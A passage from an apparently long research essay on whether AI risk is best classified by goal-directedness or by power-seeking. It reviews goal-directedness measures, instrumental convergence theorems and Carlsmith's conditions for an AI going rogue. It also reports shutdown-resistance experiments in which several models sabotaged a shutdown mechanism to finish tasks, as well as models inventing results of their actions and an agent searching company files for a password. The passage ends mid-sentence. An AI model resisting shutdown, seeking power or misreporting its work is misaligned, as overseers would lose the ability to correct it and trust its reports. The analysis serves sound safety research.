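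The model mostly adapted, but not completely. In the mazes without a door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It might have a weak goal of collecting keys, or only a habit learned from games and stories in which keys are useful, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two.

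### Scoring how strongly behaviour points to a goal

Both of these tests determine whether something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead turn Dennett's idea into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

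To calculate the score, we first choose the goal, such as getting cheese. We then model how systems with different levels of skill would pursue that goal. Each model makes the system as random as it can be for its level of skill, so that we don't assume more than we need to ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). We pick the model that best predicts the real system and subtract the accuracy of a random guess. For a single decision, the formula is

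MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of possible actions, P_β(action) is the probability that the model gives to the action the system actually takes, and β is the skill level. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it nearly always does what is best for the goal.

Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The best model for this mouse also gives 90% to going towards the cheese. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the score is

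0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) − log₂(0.5) = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

MacDermott and colleagues work out the 80% case with natural logarithms, which give 0.19 instead of 0.28 and a maximum of 0.69 instead of 1. The last row is correct, since a mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it 90% of the time. Either pattern is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

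The score helps with the twitching robot, which maximised a utility function made to fit its exact movements. MacDermott and colleagues can restrict the goals they consider to a system's effects on the world, leaving out its own actions. If they allowed goals about actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the top score. They say that, for the same reason, there would be little point in measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes.

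The opposite error is also possible, because a system that works hard to gain influence over its users could get a low score if nobody thinks to measure influence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the goal is absent. Larger problems also allow higher scores. One choice between two actions can provide at most 1 bit, while ten such choices can provide up to 10, so we can't directly compare the scores of systems that face different tasks.

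Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system has goals than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested a program on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the goal from one square to several. A program that did the task perfectly scored lower for goal-directedness as the goal grew, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was consistent with the narrower goal of reaching those squares in particular.

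They also prove a result that could help inspectors. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier events, its score for those events will be at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, if a system can influence next year's election only through what it does to the voter register this week, inspectors don't have to wait until next year for evidence. But the events they measure must cover every route by which the system could affect the election.

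These tests give different results for the thermostat because they measure different things. Orseau and colleagues treat it as borderline, and Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers. On the MEG score, a thermostat that always makes the one right choice for the room's temperature gets the maximum of 1 bit per decision. Describing a system in a report only as "goal-directed" therefore leaves unclear which of these properties is meant.

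### Looking for goals inside the system

We might hope to avoid these choices by looking inside a system for its goals. Xu and Rivera compare choosing a policy at random with choosing a reward at random and finding a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that the reward-based method would produce it, divided by the probability that the random method would. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups. If each method produced half the policies and the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from the reward-based one, its goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

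In a stricter version, only a few situations earn a reward, so doing well should require looking further ahead. Xu and Rivera tried to apply this to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it further on maths problems, grading some on every piece of text and others on only one randomly chosen piece. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to tell the two groups apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models graded on ten pieces between the two groups.

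This shows that a classifier can detect the style of training. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model graded on one piece of text also learns less from each problem, and the classifier may have detected that instead. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, so they had nothing definite to check the classifier against.

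Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this approach can work. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems don't store goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

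They are right that one goal can take many forms, but the experiment doesn't show that nobody can find goals inside systems. Their classifiers used the weights of small networks, while Xu and Rivera used the activity of a network as it ran. Arghal and colleagues also used activity, and from it they recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model planned. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

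Even so, a map that shows the goal square doesn't prove that the model wants to reach it. A mouse that has just eaten may know where the cheese is without wanting it. To test that, researchers would need to alter the map, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's plans.

### How hard a model tries

A system might fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

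goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choices, so its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

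Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five simulated blocks and four main tasks:

- build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements that contain random errors;
- work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height;
- work this out and build the towers, even though 20% of moves go wrong and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears;
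- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers gave it the parts of these tasks separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had separately.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

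The scores didn't depend only on ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its only task, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did much worse than it could have.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is some of the best evidence that goal-directedness is a real property of a model, because we would not expect a pattern that existed only in the researchers' description of one task to appear in the others. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues want tests on hundreds of tasks in many settings. They also left out models that reason at length before they answer, because those models often invented the results of their own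 actions.

The score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model pursuing those goals would seem to put little effort into the block task. This seriously limits the score's use for dividing risk, because the category that worries people is goals nobody gave the system, and a model quietly working towards such a goal might score low.

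### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples change the mouse's surroundings. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks just like one wandering about. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we again can't tell from its choices whether it wanted to be there.

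"Measuring Goal-Directedness" concedes that the MEG score is 0 in the maze without cheese, because the mouse can't affect the result. It also says that the black hole's score depends on how we describe the situation. These examples don't seem very damaging if the score measures evidence of a goal. A hungry mouse is still hungry in a maze without cheese, and we can find out by adding some. Similarly, a test may reveal nothing about an AI system's goal if the system can't pursue it during the test. For example, a system that would copy itself to another computer if it could will look harmless on a machine with no network connection.

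It is harder to say exactly which goal a system has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can add conditions like these forever, and each one gives a slightly different goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. Similarly, an AI system that wants to finish its work and one that wants to finish it only when somebody is checking will behave identically as long as somebody checks.

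*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, which makes it harder to infer either from its actions. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can work out from its actions where it believes the food is. But if a language model gives a false answer, it might want to mislead us or it might be wrong.

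We can narrow down the possibilities with further experiments, such as offering the mouse cream cheese or giving the AI system evidence that nobody is checking. We will never rule out every alternative, but to classify a risk we only need to rule out those that would change the classification. If a system disables its off switch so that it can finish a report, it hardly matters for this purpose whether its goal is to finish that report or all reports of that kind.

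In their last example, two mice share a maze and can see what each other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and so on. The method behind the MEG score assumes one agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. Game theory can handle several agents, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

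This is a problem for measuring AI systems that work with people and with each other. But there could still be something to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. In chess, for example, there is a fact about which moves are best, even though nobody can calculate perfect play.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how systems behave in realistic simulations than assign goals to them. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. Their main claim is that a measurement shows how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it, not a property of the system by itself.

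### Verdicts that depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their view, an observer has to make arbitrary choices before judging whether something is an agent. They call these choices a "reference frame".

One choice researchers must make is what counts as a meaningful goal. A utility function that scores every outcome zero is consistent with any behavior, because no action could have scored higher. Researchers might exclude it by preferring goals that are simple or that help predict the system. Kenton and colleagues also accept that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the experimenter includes.

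But a verdict can depend on a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h, she moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Anyone who gives a different figure for the track is wrong. In the same way, whether the triangle in the maze was an agent depends on whether we allow agents to change their goals, but once we decide that, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same answer.

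The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame, although they mention predictive and explanatory power as possible grounds.

For dividing AI risk, the choice of frame doesn't have to be arbitrary, because we want to predict what a system will do in situations it hasn't met, especially when people try to stop it. A frame that counts the twitching robot as goal-directed fails at this, since we can't use "it wants to twitch exactly as it did" to predict what the robot will do if someone blocks its way. Dennett's view that the patterns are real seems right to the extent that people who choose a frame don't also choose whether its predictions come true.

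A division by goal-directedness would therefore have to state four things:

- the boundary: whether "the system" includes its tools, its notes, the people who approve its actions and the process that trained it;
- the outcomes: what the system might be trying to bring about, such as a finished program or its own survival;
- the alternative: which other explanation the goal has to beat, such as habit or chance, and by how much;
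- the changes: which new situations the system has to adapt to.

An analyst might ask whether the programming system that searched a company's files for a password did so to finish the program, counting the model, its tools and its notes as part of the system, but not its training. Inspectors could then run the system many times and remove the need for a password in half of the runs. If it searches for one in 80% of the runs that need it and 2% of those that don't, the search is aimed at finishing the program, and a habit would be a poor explanation. If it searches equally often in both, it probably has a habit of looking for passwords or is looking for them for another purpose.

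The analyst would still have to decide how large the difference needs to be. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose in levels, which they intend as thresholds for managing risk. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps a goal within a single context or over a short time. Someone could set the threshold for "goal-directed" at level 1 or level 2, and some systems would meet the first threshold but not the second.

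The choice of boundary could change the figures even more. In the earlier table, unintended goals accounted for 9 points of the 14% total risk. Suppose that 4 of those 9 points come from systems that act on habits learned in training and would not adapt if their actions stopped working. An analyst who looks only at the finished systems will attribute 5 points to unintended goals, while one who includes the training process will attribute 9. Both could be right about every system and agree on the 14% total, but their figures for unintended goals measure different things.

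## Whether pursuing goals leads to seeking power

Dangerous AI systems could be classified by whether they have goals or by whether they seek power. The choice would hardly matter if nearly every capable system with a goal sought power, because both criteria would pick out nearly the same systems. But if many of these systems never seek power, the goal-directed category is much larger than the power-seeking one and may include many harmless systems.

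The usual reason for expecting systems that pursue goals to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, including power, are useful for a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake). Stephen Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney gives the standard examples. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists, so almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from making it want as few as possible. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals.

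Bostrom added that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these means. Thorstad thinks that this step hides a big jump, and he separates three claims:

- power would help to achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power;
- they would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

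An agent can find something useful and still not pursue it no matter what, because it has other goals too, as in Thorstad's example of the bank robbery. Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents will pursue it to an extreme degree.

### Measuring power across many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence. Shah, a co-author, doubts that intelligence alone gives a system goals. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines either its next state or the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, and a reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a number between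 0 and 1. A higher γ makes the agent more patient.

Their measure of power, which appeared earlier in simplified form, is as follows for a state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could expect from s onwards if it acted perfectly. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

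Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with three doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. We don't know what the robot values, so we draw the reward for each place independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely.

After shutdown the robot has no choices left, and its average reward is 1/2. In the corridor it can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so the corridor has a POWER of 3/4. We can check the formula with γ = 0.9 on a draw in which the best room is worth 0.8. The rewards after the corridor add up to 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the value of the best room.

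If the robot is patient enough to ignore the time it spends in the corridor, it heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot avoids shutdown in three quarters of the draws. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the draws.

This doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, and assign them to the four end states in every possible order. Only six of the 24 orders put the 10 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of long-run possibilities that contains a copy of the set from another choice, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while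 staying alive leads to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

Turner and colleagues' proofs cover only optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely. In some of these worlds, moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that very patient agents will gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. They also note that their method counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although designers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others.

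### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely act perfectly, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces perfection with a looser condition. A decision-maker is retargetable from death to survival if any settings that make it choose death can be rearranged to make it choose survival. If n rearrangements always do this, and no two lead to the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death.

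Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, which kills him, or with a cherry or an apple, and he values the three at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A fruit is worth the most in four of the six possible orders, so under most orders he does best by surviving. Survival is also the more common outcome for some programs that don't maximise anything. A program that picks one of the three endings at random survives two thirds of the time, and one with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that chooses the ghost only at 1 survives on five of the six settings. The result doesn't cover a program that chooses the ghost on every setting, because changing its settings can't redirect it to a fruit.

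In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that was long very difficult for AI systems, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Changing the reward couldn't make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable in this way. A different algorithm might be able to explore a few more rooms and be rewarded for the items it holds at the end. It can stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword further on, but it will leave to get the sword if we swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method has to be able to train systems for many different tasks. They therefore expect that training will eventually produce systems that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward.

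In the same game, whether the agent survives depends heavily on what its goals are about. At the start, the agent has five possible actions. Suppose four of them kill it and only climbing down a ladder keeps it alive. If it values the actions themselves, and we draw their values at random, it will choose a deadly action in 80% of the draws. If it values where it ends up, it will climb down the ladder in most draws. The theorems predict that an agent will try to survive only if it already cares about outcomes, so they don't answer Shah's objection that a perfectly coherent robot might do nothing but twitch.

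The reward that developers choose also doesn't determine what the trained system will aim at, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote citing Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that training would produce. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that rewards and goals may still be connected, because different rewards would probably lead to different goals, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change their priorities.

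Thorstad lists a later paper, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), among those that build on the same model. Its title claims that power-seeking can be "probable and predictive for trained agents". One way to support such a claim is to count only the goals that training leaves open. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to move boxes and never switches it off while it is working. The training makes any goal that would have led to dropped boxes unlikely. But it hasn't favoured goals that accept being switched off over goals that resist it, so the earlier counting might apply to the goals that remain. If the company had also switched the robot off during training and rewarded it for allowing this, the remaining goals would be very different. Anyone making this kind of argument therefore has to specify what the training covered.

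### Goals are not random draws

Thorstad's main objection is that we can't learn much about what an actual agent will do by counting rearrangements. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three quarters of the possible rearrangements of these values, his best option is a crime. That doesn't mean he is lucky to be harmless, or that someone with a slightly different upbringing would probably have been a murderer. Adding more possible crimes to the list would increase that share without making him more dangerous. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligent system with imperfect but reasonable training could reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

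He is right that the share of rearrangements isn't a probability. If developers deliberately train a system to accept shutdown, we shouldn't assume a 75% chance that it will resist. But his objection doesn't show that the training will work. We have far less experience of how AI systems acquire their values than of how children come to care about old ladies.

Thorstad offers some evidence that the training will go well enough. The known cases of systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple programs, such as one that was trained to open chests with keys and began collecting keys for their own sake. Language models understand human instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and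 gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because a system can know what people want without caring about it, and the model had nothing to gain by answering differently in a chat about an imaginary case. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

His other objection to the counting is harder to answer. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the robot's case, Dreamland might have nine states, while the corridor still leads to three rooms. The best of these twelve states is in Dreamland for three quarters of the randomly drawn goals, so under most goals the robot does best by going there. If counting states really predicts what a system will do, developers can remove the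 danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states.

The second answer is surely correct, so the figure of three quarters depended on our decision to count three rooms and one shutdown state. But a system can have a good reason to avoid shutdown that doesn't depend on how we count states. If a company trains a system to finish software projects, the system can't finish them after someone switches it off. This argument applies to fewer goals than the theorems do, but developers try to give their systems goals of this kind.

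### How far the tendency goes

The bias towards keeping options open is strong when the alternative is shutdown, but it can be very weak otherwise. If the robot chose between a corridor with three rooms and one with two, it would take the one with more rooms in 60% of the draws. If the corridors had 101 rooms and 100, it would do so in only 50.2%. Most decisions a working AI system faces are probably more like choosing between two corridors than choosing between a corridor and shutdown.

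In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines which means are in fact convergent. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people would leave fewer agents to interact with, which removes some options. An agent could also prefer to keep its options open without trying to maximise the chance that they stay open. For instance, a driver might keep a spare key in case she loses the first, without hiring someone to guard it. Gallow concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want.

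He also warns against making the claim true by definition, as it would be if "power" just meant the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything. Tarsney accepts that his own simplest results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative. An agent that survives could always do nothing, and so let happen whatever would have happened without it. Under slightly idealised assumptions, survival therefore gives it every possibility that destruction would have left, and usually others as well. An agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to prefer the larger set, and it may make some sacrifice or take some risk to get it. This reasoning avoids the Dreamland problem, because the possibilities inside Dreamland don't include the ones outside.

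However, most real choices open up some possibilities and close others, as with the factory and the television station. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his example, four companies are competing for a contract, and an official can take one of two posts. The first would let her exclude one company, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance of winning. The second would let her favour one company, which raises its chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

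| What the official wants | Chance of getting it if she can exclude one company | Chance of getting it if she can favour one company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone except company A | 100% | 83% |
| Only company A | 33% | 50% |

An official who is easy to please would prefer a post that lets her exclude a company, while one who is hard to please would prefer a post that lets her favour one. We can't say which post gives more power until we know which kind of official she is. Near-absolute power is the exception, because a third post that let her name the winner would suit either kind of official at least as well as the other two. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us little in a world where many people and AI systems check one another, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

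Tarsney also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from someone else. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with any topping one of them suggested, each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as would probably happen if an AI system wanted something that most of humanity opposed.

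Even a weak tendency to seek power could matter a great deal. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. That depends on its circumstances as well as its goals.

### Carlsmith's conditions

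In a 2025 essay on those circumstances, Carlsmith says that people, including himself in some earlier work, often leave instrumental convergence too vague. Showing that an AI system has some reason to seek power doesn't show that it will, because it may have stronger reasons not to. He replaces the general tendency with three sets of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

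The first condition on agency is agentic planning, much as Carlsmith defined it in 2021. The system's plans must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. Finally, it must consider plans that involve going rogue.

The conditions on motivation require the system to care at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would be very useful. Carlsmith sets aside systems that want power for its own sake. He thinks they are a real possibility, but that predicting them would take a different argument, about the specific motives that training produces.

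The conditions on incentives are that going rogue has to be the better choice overall by the system's own standards. This depends on:

- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it wants what success would bring;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- how much it dislikes the result of failing;
- how satisfied it would be with its best alternative.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. We can add some invented numbers, though he doesn't assume that AI systems will calculate so neatly. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her in those circumstances, lying and stealing cost her 30, failure is worth −50, and keeping her job is worth 40. With a chance of success p, the theft is the better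 choice if

p × (100 − 30) + (1 − p) × (−50) > 40,

which is true only when p is above 75%.

| Situation | Value of trying to steal | Value of keeping her job | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of success | 10 | 40 | Keeps her job |
| 99% chance of success | 68.8 | 40 | Steals |
| 99% chance, but lying and stealing cost her 70 | 29.2 | 40 | Keeps her job |
| 99% chance, but she loves her job | 68.8 | 80 | Keeps her job |

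The money is useful to her in every row, but she steals in only one. Thorstad similarly distinguishes between power being useful for an agent's goal and the agent pursuing power. Carlsmith's framework adds a way to work out when an agent that would find power useful would pursue it.

It also explains why these details got so little attention in older arguments about AI. Those arguments were usually about a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure, because it would hardly ever fail. If it objected to one method, such as lying, it could probably find another it didn't object to. It would then go ahead if it preferred the result even slightly to its best alternative. Bostrom imagined a system that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure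 it has succeeded. That would be absurd if the attempt carried even a small risk of someone destroying the paperclip.

Very easy takeover makes power attractive to a much wider range of agents, but some would still refuse it. Thorstad says that most people find ruling the world rather unappealing, so they might turn it down even if it required nothing of them. Carlsmith also allows that an AI system could dislike what success would bring.

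Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, by default. Companies want systems that can run a week-long coding project or help a business grow over five years, which requires planning and caring about results. A system could also come to care about the distant future without anyone intending it, for example if it learned to prevent harm without any limit on when the harm would occur. He finds it much less clear that the conditions on incentives will be met, even for superintelligent systems.

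Carlsmith's doubt is partly about whether a single system would be so far ahead of everyone else. Slightly weaker systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. But this protection fails if the systems cooperate against people, or if several go rogue separately. He thinks we are probably heading for a situation in which people stay in control only because their efforts to restrict AI systems succeed or because the systems choose not to take over.

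These conditions also give developers more ways to intervene. They can change a system's motivations, which he calls motivation control, or change what it is able to do, which he calls option control. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the extremes, such as a system so well aligned that we could trust it with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold whatever the system's motivations were. Societies usually prevent crime with a mixture of the two, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

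### When the two lines come together

Seeking power is itself a goal, so every power-seeking system is goal-directed. The open question is how many goal-directed systems seek power. Nearly all of them do if they care about outcomes over long periods, can gain near-absolute power with little risk, and have no strong objection to doing so. Tarsney and Carlsmith reach similar conclusions about near-absolute power by different methods, which is some reason to trust those conclusions. Where the three conditions hold, an analyst could divide systems by either goal-directedness or power-seeking and classify almost all of them the same way.

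When any of these conditions fails, a goal-directed system has no good reason to seize power. It may have a goal that it must reach within the hour, it may have learned to value staying under human control, or it may have little chance of getting away with it. Anyone who draws the line at goal-directedness will count such systems as dangerous, while anyone who draws it at power-seeking will count them as safe for now.

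The system that couldn't get away with seeking power may refrain only for now, because its chance of success can change. The employee became a thief when her chance of success rose from 50% to 99%, even though what she wanted stayed the same. An AI system could likewise start seeking power because its company gave it access to more computers or dismissed the staff who checked its work. The company would have to reassess the system after each change of this kind, even if nobody had retrained it.

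## How experiments and incidents fall under each division

The employee and her payment system are imaginary, but researchers and companies have recorded many real cases of AI systems doing things that nobody wanted. Some of these cases get the same classification under every division, but others, including one of the most serious incidents so far, do not, so the arguments over definitions matter in practice.

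### Random errors and consistent errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while a confused system should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this contrast to study how more capable models will fail. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

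error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 8 and 16 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 6 and 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". They used squared errors like these for programming tasks and a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

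Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that was random. Models reason for longer about harder questions, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a much larger share of their error was random.

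The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of those errors fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias fell much more than variance. These networks seem to have learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

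Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, goals would account for less of the risk than the Misspecified Goal argument implies.

That conclusion needs care, because the random share of error can grow even while both kinds of error fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the total error drops from 10 to 2, but the random share rises from 20% to 50%. The conclusion also depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified reward, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if one did. Much of the concern about misaligned goals is about such rewards. In the programming tasks, a model that passed every test by cheating would count as having made no errors.

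### Tests that look like self-preservation

One of the safety questions was about disconnection, and Sonnet 4 answered it differently almost every time. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, went further and tried to switch models off. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

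Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always end it. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's earlier account, describes a series of increasingly firm instructions. The firmest said that the model must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction to follow. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

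| What the user told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The first figure looks alarming partly because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save unfinished work. When the model didn't comply despite a warning, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after the task was finished. The team concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of models with their own agenda.

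Perfect results in 1,000 runs don't rule out rare failures. A system that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through without one:

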